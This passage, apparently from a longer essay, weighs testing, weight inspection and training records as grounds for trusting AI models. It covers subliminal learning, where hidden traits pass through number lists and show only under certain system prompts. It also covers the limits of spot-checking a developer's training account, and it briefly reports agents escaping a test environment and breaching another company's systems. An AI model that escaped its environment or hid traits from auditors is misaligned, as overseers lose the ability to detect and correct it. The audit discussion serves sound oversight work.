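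Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) investigated when this happens in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They trained each student on 10,000 lists, then asked it 50 questions about the trait, 100 times each. They fine-tuned the students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The adapter's "rank" determines how many weights it adds. Students picked up the trait most strongly at intermediate ranks, and did not pick it up when all the weights were trained.

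It also depended heavily on the system prompt. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned a wolf, at rank 32. The figure before fine-tuning was 8.9%.

| System prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no system prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
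| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

In the single set-up described in the middle row, the student mentions wolves in 95.7% of its answers with one system prompt and in 0.7% with another. A tester who used no system prompt would find 13.0% and might dismiss it. The training record would show which system prompt the developer had used in fine-tuning, and therefore which one to try.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an artefact of LoRA. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* mentions another group that also found the effect only with low-rank training but regards this as part of the mechanism. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and models of the GPT-4.1 family, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, but OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning procedure, so the disagreement is hard to settle for commercial models.

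The teacher and student normally need to have started from the same weights for the student to pick up the teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A love of wolves slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, through internal connections unrelated to the meaning of numbers or wolves. A student with the same connections can reproduce the change by acquiring the same preference, but a student with different connections would have to reproduce it another way. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers within each answer removes the effect.

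The signal may be simpler in some models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced all the numbers in a teacher's lists with random draws that kept only the frequencies of the first numbers it had written. In three variants of a small model, between 40% and 92% of the effect remained. This result is hard to reconcile with those from shuffling, though the models were different. In either case the data contain the signal, but a person reading the lists cannot recognise it as a liking for wolves.

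To judge such data, an auditor has to know which model wrote them, what traits it had and which weights the student started from. The auditor may also need to look further back than the immediate teacher. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed traits through successive generations of models, each learning from the one before, and found that a trait faded only slowly once it had reached the first student. Testing the student for the teacher's trait may also miss the effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's trait can appear in the student as a different trait, sometimes more strongly than the original.

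Inspecting a model's weights can work better than reading its training data in this case. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified students' traits without using the training data, by comparing the changes in their weights with directions that represented particular words in the original model. An inspector using this method needs the weights from before the fine-tuning, which are part of the model's training history.

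### Whether the record is accurate

An operator who relies on a training record has to trust whoever wrote it. Developers have commercial reasons to leave things out, since data and methods are trade secrets. Outsiders can find it hard to learn much even after a serious failure. Goyal and colleagues describe what followed when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation. They worked from seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The breach did not trigger California's reporting requirement, because SB 53 defines the incidents developers must report very narrowly.

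An honest developer can also be wrong about its own training. In system cards from 2026 (the documents that developers publish about a model's training and tests), developers reported their own mistakes. In one kind, graders saw the model's written reasoning when they should have seen only its answers. Because graders decide what training rewards, this can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader. Developers also read a model's reasoning to check whether the model is planning something harmful, and harmless-looking reasoning is weaker evidence if training rewarded the model for producing it.

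Before the developer noticed such a mistake, it would have recorded in good faith that graders never saw the reasoning. A careful reader should change their view of the model when the developer corrects the record. The disclosure counts in the developer's favour, because a company that wanted only to look good could have kept quiet. It is also a reminder that there may be other errors nobody has found.

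Someone who doubts a training record can test parts of it on the finished model. If a developer claims that a text was absent from the training data and the model recites it, the claim is probably false. OpenAI used this method to detect exposure to SWE-bench Verified. Failure to recite a text is only weak evidence that it was absent, and the test works better on long, distinctive texts than on lists of numbers.

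A stronger check is to repeat the training. The checker needs the starting weights, the data in their original order, the seeds, the code and the optimiser's stored state. If the result matches the published weights, the stated data are at least sufficient to produce them. Repeating the whole training of a large model would take about as much computing as the original, so a more practical check is to repeat only a few of the intervals between copies of the weights and optimiser's state that the developer saved during training. The developer should publish digital fingerprints of all the copies before the checker chooses the intervals, so that any later change to the copies can be detected.

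Suppose there are 1,000 intervals, and the developer has given a false account of 10. A checker who repeats 100 of them at random will pick at least one false interval with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If only one interval is false, the chance of catching it is 10%. This is a serious limitation because Betley and colleagues changed a model's character with 6,000 examples, and a developer could fit that many into a small part of a long training run. The checker would do better to repeat all of the final fine-tuning, which takes much less computation than the rest, and sample only the earlier training. Even then, a short episode of harmful training in the middle could go unnoticed.

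Rounding is a further difficulty because it affects training as well as use, and each training step builds on the slightly different weights left by the one before. Ginjala and colleagues did not force their software to add in a fixed order, so they could not rule out rounding as a cause of the differences between their speech recognisers. A checker must either reproduce the order of addition exactly or allow a tolerance, and a dishonest developer could try to keep its changes within that tolerance.

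Checks of this kind also require the developer to show someone the data, or to let a trusted party run the calculation where the data are stored. They confirm which data went into the training, but not where the data came from. A checker might prove that training on 10,000 lists of numbers turned one file of weights into another. To find out that the lists came from a model that favoured wolves, the checker would have to trace the model that wrote them, and possibly the models it had learned from.

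## Inspection, testing or provenance as the ground for reliance

An operator may have a test score, a partial reading of the weights and the developer's account of the training. Philosophers and engineers disagree about which of these can justify relying on a model's outputs. Some think a good record and sound working practices are enough, even if nobody understands the model. Others think that judging a model's reliability requires understanding at least part of it.

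### Judging an algorithm from outside

The best-developed case for doing without inspection is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek proposed for computer simulations. It adapts process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. In their example, Peter is justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4 because counting small numbers usually gives the right answer, even if he does not know why counting works.

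Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. By his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. He adds that developers must have specified, coded and maintained the algorithm using "reliability indicators", which are methods, measurements and practices that count in favour of its reliability. He divides them into three types:

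- *Technical performance* includes accuracy, error rates and benchmark results, and also how developers collected the data and chose the settings.
- *Scientific practice* concerns how well the algorithm incorporates the concepts, theories and expert knowledge of its field.
- *The social construction of reliability* covers debate, replication and the other ways in which communities come to accept or reject an algorithm.

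Both test results and training history can therefore count as indicators, but the theory does not require anyone to look inside the model. The search system BenevolentAI illustrates the appeal of this. It identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers objected that the drug might weaken defences against other viruses, especially in people with immune deficiencies. The original team largely accepted this limit, and laboratory tests later supported their belief in the drug. Scientists could settle these questions without tracing how the system had searched its data.

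Durán also compares algorithms to microscopes, which scientists trust partly because makers use the laws of optics to build and calibrate them. But those laws explain how a microscope forms an image, and nobody has a comparable theory of trained networks, so the comparison supports his view less than it seems to. He leaves open how indicators confer reliability and what to do when they conflict. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) offers a related theory that puts more emphasis on how each component confers reliability. Grote and colleagues raise the further problem that the theory relies on a field's existing standards for using models well. In criminal justice, for example, people still dispute how far judges should rely on algorithmic estimates of risk.

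### The network that sorted faces

Durán's main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify faces as criminal or non-criminal. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people without convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted for crimes. Wu and Zhang reported a score of 0.9540.

Durán takes this to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time, but the score is an AUC, not an accuracy rate. An AUC of 0.954 means that in random pairs of photographs, one from each group, the network gives the higher "criminal" score to the photograph from the criminal group 95.4% of the time. The share of faces it labels correctly also depends on the minimum score for the label "criminal".

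Wu and Zhang then retrained the network with randomly assigned labels. Its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing, which suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two groups of photographs, though not necessarily one related to crime. Durán objects that criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and that Wu and Zhang did not connect their categories to any established research on crime. He concludes that the network did well on some indicators of technical performance but badly on scientific practice, so nobody was justified in believing its outputs.

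He also claims that inspecting the network would not have helped. Wu and Zhang could have identified the internal functions that produced an output, he argues, but using those functions to justify the output would be circular. The AUC is a test result, but his argument treats it as if it came from looking inside the network. So the example shows that a test can mislead people, but it provides little evidence about inspection.

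Durán mentions in a footnote that defenders of inspection could reply that explanation tools might show that the network ignored the scientifically relevant aspects of the pictures. This reply is stronger than its place in a footnote suggests. He says one trait the network picked out was the curvature of the mouth. An inspector who found that the network relied heavily on this would suspect that it was detecting smiles, and could check whether people smiled more often in one group of photographs. If they did, the inspector would have a specific reason to expect mistakes on photographs from elsewhere. Inspection alone would not show that "criminal" is the wrong kind of label to read off a face, because that takes knowledge of what the label means.

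Better testing could have exposed part of the problem too. Suppose the network labels 90% of each group correctly. In the original collection, it would label as criminals about 657 of the 730 people in the criminal group and 112 of the 1,120 others, so about 85% of its "criminal" labels would be correct. Now suppose someone uses it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 have convictions. With the same weights and the same AUC, it would label 90 of those 100 and 990 of the other 9,900 as criminals, so only about 8% of those labels would be correct.

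### Why a test score needs assumptions

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that statistics alone cannot establish the reliability of any model. Statistical methods can deal with errors whose distribution is known, but estimating other errors, such as those from a biased choice of data or a mistaken model, requires further assumptions. A test score predicts future performance only if the data will not change significantly, and the test cannot establish that. Infinitely many models fit any given set of past results but give different predictions for the next case. He points out that we would not accept a crazy theory just because it correctly predicted a national lottery.

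Established sciences have the same problem. Physicists tested Newton's laws for more than two centuries before discovering that the laws do not always hold. But Scorzato thinks scientific models are in a better position because they cover many phenomena with a few assumptions and usually have a stated range of application. He concludes that a model must be interpretable before anyone can assess its reliability.

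He calls a model "interpretable" if people can know all the assumptions that produce its predictions, even if they can't follow the calculation. Scientists rely on simulations with millions of operations because a few equations determine the result, and details such as the choice of random numbers make no difference. With neural networks, nobody knows which details of training matter, so he counts the initial weights among a network's assumptions. The BERT models described earlier illustrate his concern, since random details of their fine-tuning affected whether they used grammar.

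He estimates that a typical scientific model, with the theories it relies on, takes between 100 and 10,000 characters to write down. A list of 8 billion initial weights would be at least 800,000 times as long as even a 10,000-character model. But he measures complexity by the shortest available formulation, and developers normally generate initial weights with a short program and a random seed, so networks may be simpler by his measure than he supposes. His argument is more convincing if it rests on sensitivity to details, which a short seed does not reduce.

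Scorzato is right that testing needs assumptions from outside the test, but those assumptions don't have to be about how the model works. If a help line's operator tests a model on a random sample of this month's calls, knowledge of the callers may be a good reason to expect similar questions next month. Scorzato makes an exception to his demand for interpretability where people check a model's suggestions independently, as with the drug that BenevolentAI found. The demand matters most where such checks are impractical, or where users need to know how many good solutions the model missed.

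### What engineers of critical systems require

Engineers have traditionally held systems that could kill people to a higher standard, which *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls the dependability perspective. Developers and assessors must understand almost completely how such a system works, what its hazards are and how the design removes or reduces them. They must also know that the finished system implements the design correctly. They set this out in an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

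A trained component does not meet this standard because its weights come from training on examples, and no engineer chose them for reasons an assessor could check. Developers hope that a system that works on its training examples will also work on similar ones, but they can test only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast the perspective behind this standard with a "trustworthiness" perspective, on which analysis, testing and restrictions on use can provide some assurance. They see merit in both and place them at opposite ends of a spectrum.

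Their own proposals mostly avoid trusting the trained component. One is to add a guard, a simpler system that engineers understand. In a self-driving car, this can be an emergency brake that uses radar and a simple model of how vehicles move. Engineers can give strong assurance that it works under narrow conditions, such as collisions with something ahead on a highway at less than 80 miles per hour. But it may brake unnecessarily, which could cause a rear-end collision.

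Some uses of language models allow a similar approach. If a model writes a computer program, a separate verifier may be able to prove the program correct, or return a failing example so that the model can try again. A pharmacist could use a table of maximum doses to block some dangerous answers, but the table would not detect a safe dose of the wrong medicine. Such a check justifies relying on the model only as far as the faults it can detect.

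Even if a language model has no model of the world, an operator can sometimes predict how often it will be wrong without being able to predict any particular mistake. That may be enough for a help line but not for an aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore go too far when they call language models "completely unpredictable" because they lack an explicit model of the world. They also allow that implicit models may emerge in training.

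### Which process has to be reliable?

Anyone who judges an output by the reliability of the process behind it has to say which process they mean. Conee and Feldman (1998) give the example of Smith, who sees a maple tree near the house and believes it is there. The events that led to his belief are an instance of seeing, of seeing a large object in daylight, and of identifying a tree by its leaves. These kinds of process have different success rates, so a reliabilist needs a principled way to choose between them. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

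The same problem arises when a customer asks the pharmacist's model for a child's dose of a medicine.

| Process | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Models that the developer trained in this way, on all questions | 97% |
| This model, on all questions | 95% |
| This model, on medical questions | 90% |
| This model, on questions about children's doses | 70% |

If justification requires a success rate of at least 95%, the customer is justified according to the first two rows but not the last two. An even narrower process is this model answering exactly this question, on a fixed stack and with no random draw. Its success rate is either 100% or 0%, so calling it reliable just means that the answer is right. According to PhilArchive's overview of the problem, a process must be neither too broad nor too narrow, and philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

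Michael Bishop argues in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem* that some version of the generality problem affects every plausible theory of justification. Conee (2013) replies in *The specificity of the generality problem* that one version is specific to process reliabilism. Either way, inspecting the model does not avoid the practical difficulty, because someone who understood exactly how it calculates doses would still have to say which questions they were judging it on.

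In the notation used earlier, the last three rows of the table have the same weights θ and differ only in the population of questions D. The top row also leaves the weights open. If H is the way the developer trains models, and P(θ | H) is the probability that this training produces the weights θ, the average reliability of such models is

R(H) = Σ P(θ | H) × R(θ, s, D, c)

where the sum runs over all the weights that the training could produce. Training history tells us about this average, but someone who has a particular file needs the value of R for that file. Suppose nine models in ten from this training answer 98% of questions correctly, and the rest answer 70%. The average is 95.2%, although no single model has that success rate. A health service that orders 100 separately trained models can plan with the average. The pharmacist has only one model and needs to know which sort it is.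 Fifty test questions would probably settle this, because the better sort would get about one wrong and the worse sort about 15.

The choice of population can depend partly on the decision at hand. A pharmacist deciding whether to install the model should consider all the questions customers will ask, while a parent about to give a child medicine should consider questions about children's doses. According to Grote and colleagues, the philosopher Stefan Buijsman thinks it is enough for a process to be reliable in a local range of similar circumstances. Durán also accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. He mentions IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose outputs in South Korea and Denmark often failed to match local doctors' best diagnoses.

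A narrower population is usually more relevant, but there is less evidence about it. Suppose the pharmacist asks 1,000 test questions and the model gets them all right. A model with an overall error rate of 0.3% would do this about one time in 20. If only 40 of the questions concern children's doses, a model that gets 7% of such questions wrong would also get all 40 right about one time in 20. The pharmacist may therefore have to rely on results from other questions, or from other models produced by the same training.

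### Track records and updated models

An update can replace a model's weights while the product keeps its name and a reputation based on the old weights. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a doctor who enters the same findings for two patients with the same symptoms and medical history, but gets different diagnoses because the developer updated the model between the consultations. The doctor cannot assume that the later diagnosis is better, because an update can make a model worse on some cases even if it improves average performance.

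Durán and Formanek rely on the principle that a process that is reliable in one situation will very probably be reliable in a similar one, other things being equal. After an update, other things are not equal, so the old model's record is evidence about the new model only to the extent that the update preserved whatever made the old model reliable.

Hatherley discusses the compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Suppose the old model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, the new one answers 920, and the compatibility score is 95%. The new model makes 80 mistakes, down from 100, but 45 of them (5% of 900) are on questions the old model answered correctly. Users who had learned when to trust the old model may miss these mistakes. Hatherley cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which people and models working together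 performed worse after an update, until the users had adjusted.

Developers can help by telling users what has changed. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) count good management of versions and updates as an indicator of reliability. Such management is a reason to expect the developer to notice a decline, but it does not replace testing the new weights. Comparing the old and new files shows whether the weights have changed. If they have not, and the stack and the questions are also the same, the old record still applies in full.

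### What reliability is and how to find out about it

The determination claim helps separate disagreements about what reliability is from disagreements about how to assess it. Suppose a careful developer trains a model and meets all of Durán's indicators, and someone else types the same weights into a file without testing anything. As the earlier comparison of identical files showed, the two models are equally reliable if the stack, the questions and the standard are the same. But Durán's definition requires a reliable algorithm to have come about with the help of indicators, so on that definition only the careful developer's model is reliable.

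That cannot be right if reliability means producing true outputs most of the time. Ferrario and colleagues avoid the problem by treating reliability as a tendency to give adequate results in the cases where people use the algorithm. Indicators are then evidence of that tendency, and later information can overturn them. This version of computational reliabilism is compatible with the determination claim. The careful developer's practices give us a reason to expect reliability but are not part of it.

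Some remaining disputes are about which standard c to apply. Wu and Zhang counted an output as correct if it matched the label on a photograph, whereas Durán asks whether anyone could be justified in calling the person in the photograph a criminal. He also discusses a network that predicted a low risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Although the prediction was statistically accurate, doctors expected the model to assume the same care for everyone, but the data reflected differences in care. Inspecting the model or knowing where the data came from could reveal this mismatch, but neither could settle which risk the model ought to predict.

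Other disputes concern the range of cases in which a model must be reliable. Vandenburgh argues in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) that accuracy is not enough for knowledge, because a model must also avoid error in situations that could have arisen but did not. Scorzato worries about circumstances that nobody can foresee. A model may meet the help line's requirement and fail theirs, even if nobody is mistaken about its weights or test results.

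Bloomfield and Rushby's demands are mainly about knowledge. An engineer who follows the dependability perspective can accept that a trained component may be highly reliable and still refuse to install it, because nobody can show with enough confidence that it is. The accessibility claim is also about knowledge. If inspectors could establish that a component would work in the relevant cases, much of the engineer's objection would disappear.

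A pharmacist deciding whether to install a model needs evidence that it is reliable, even if computational reliabilism is correct. That theory says that people are justified in accepting an algorithm's outputs if the algorithm is in fact reliable. It is externalist, which means that justification can depend on facts the person does not know. A pharmacist who installed an untested model would therefore be justified in accepting its answers if it happened to be reliable. But a pharmacist who is still deciding cannot use that justification, because it depends on a fact they do not yet know.

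If benchmark scores and training records count as evidence of a model's reliability, there is no reason in principle to exclude inspection. Grote and colleagues point out that tools for explaining models can be wrong, disagree with one another and be vulnerable to deliberate deception. These problems are reasons to test the tools rather than exclude them. An inspection method that has found planted faults has a track record, so a reliabilist should give weight to its results for faults of the same kinds.
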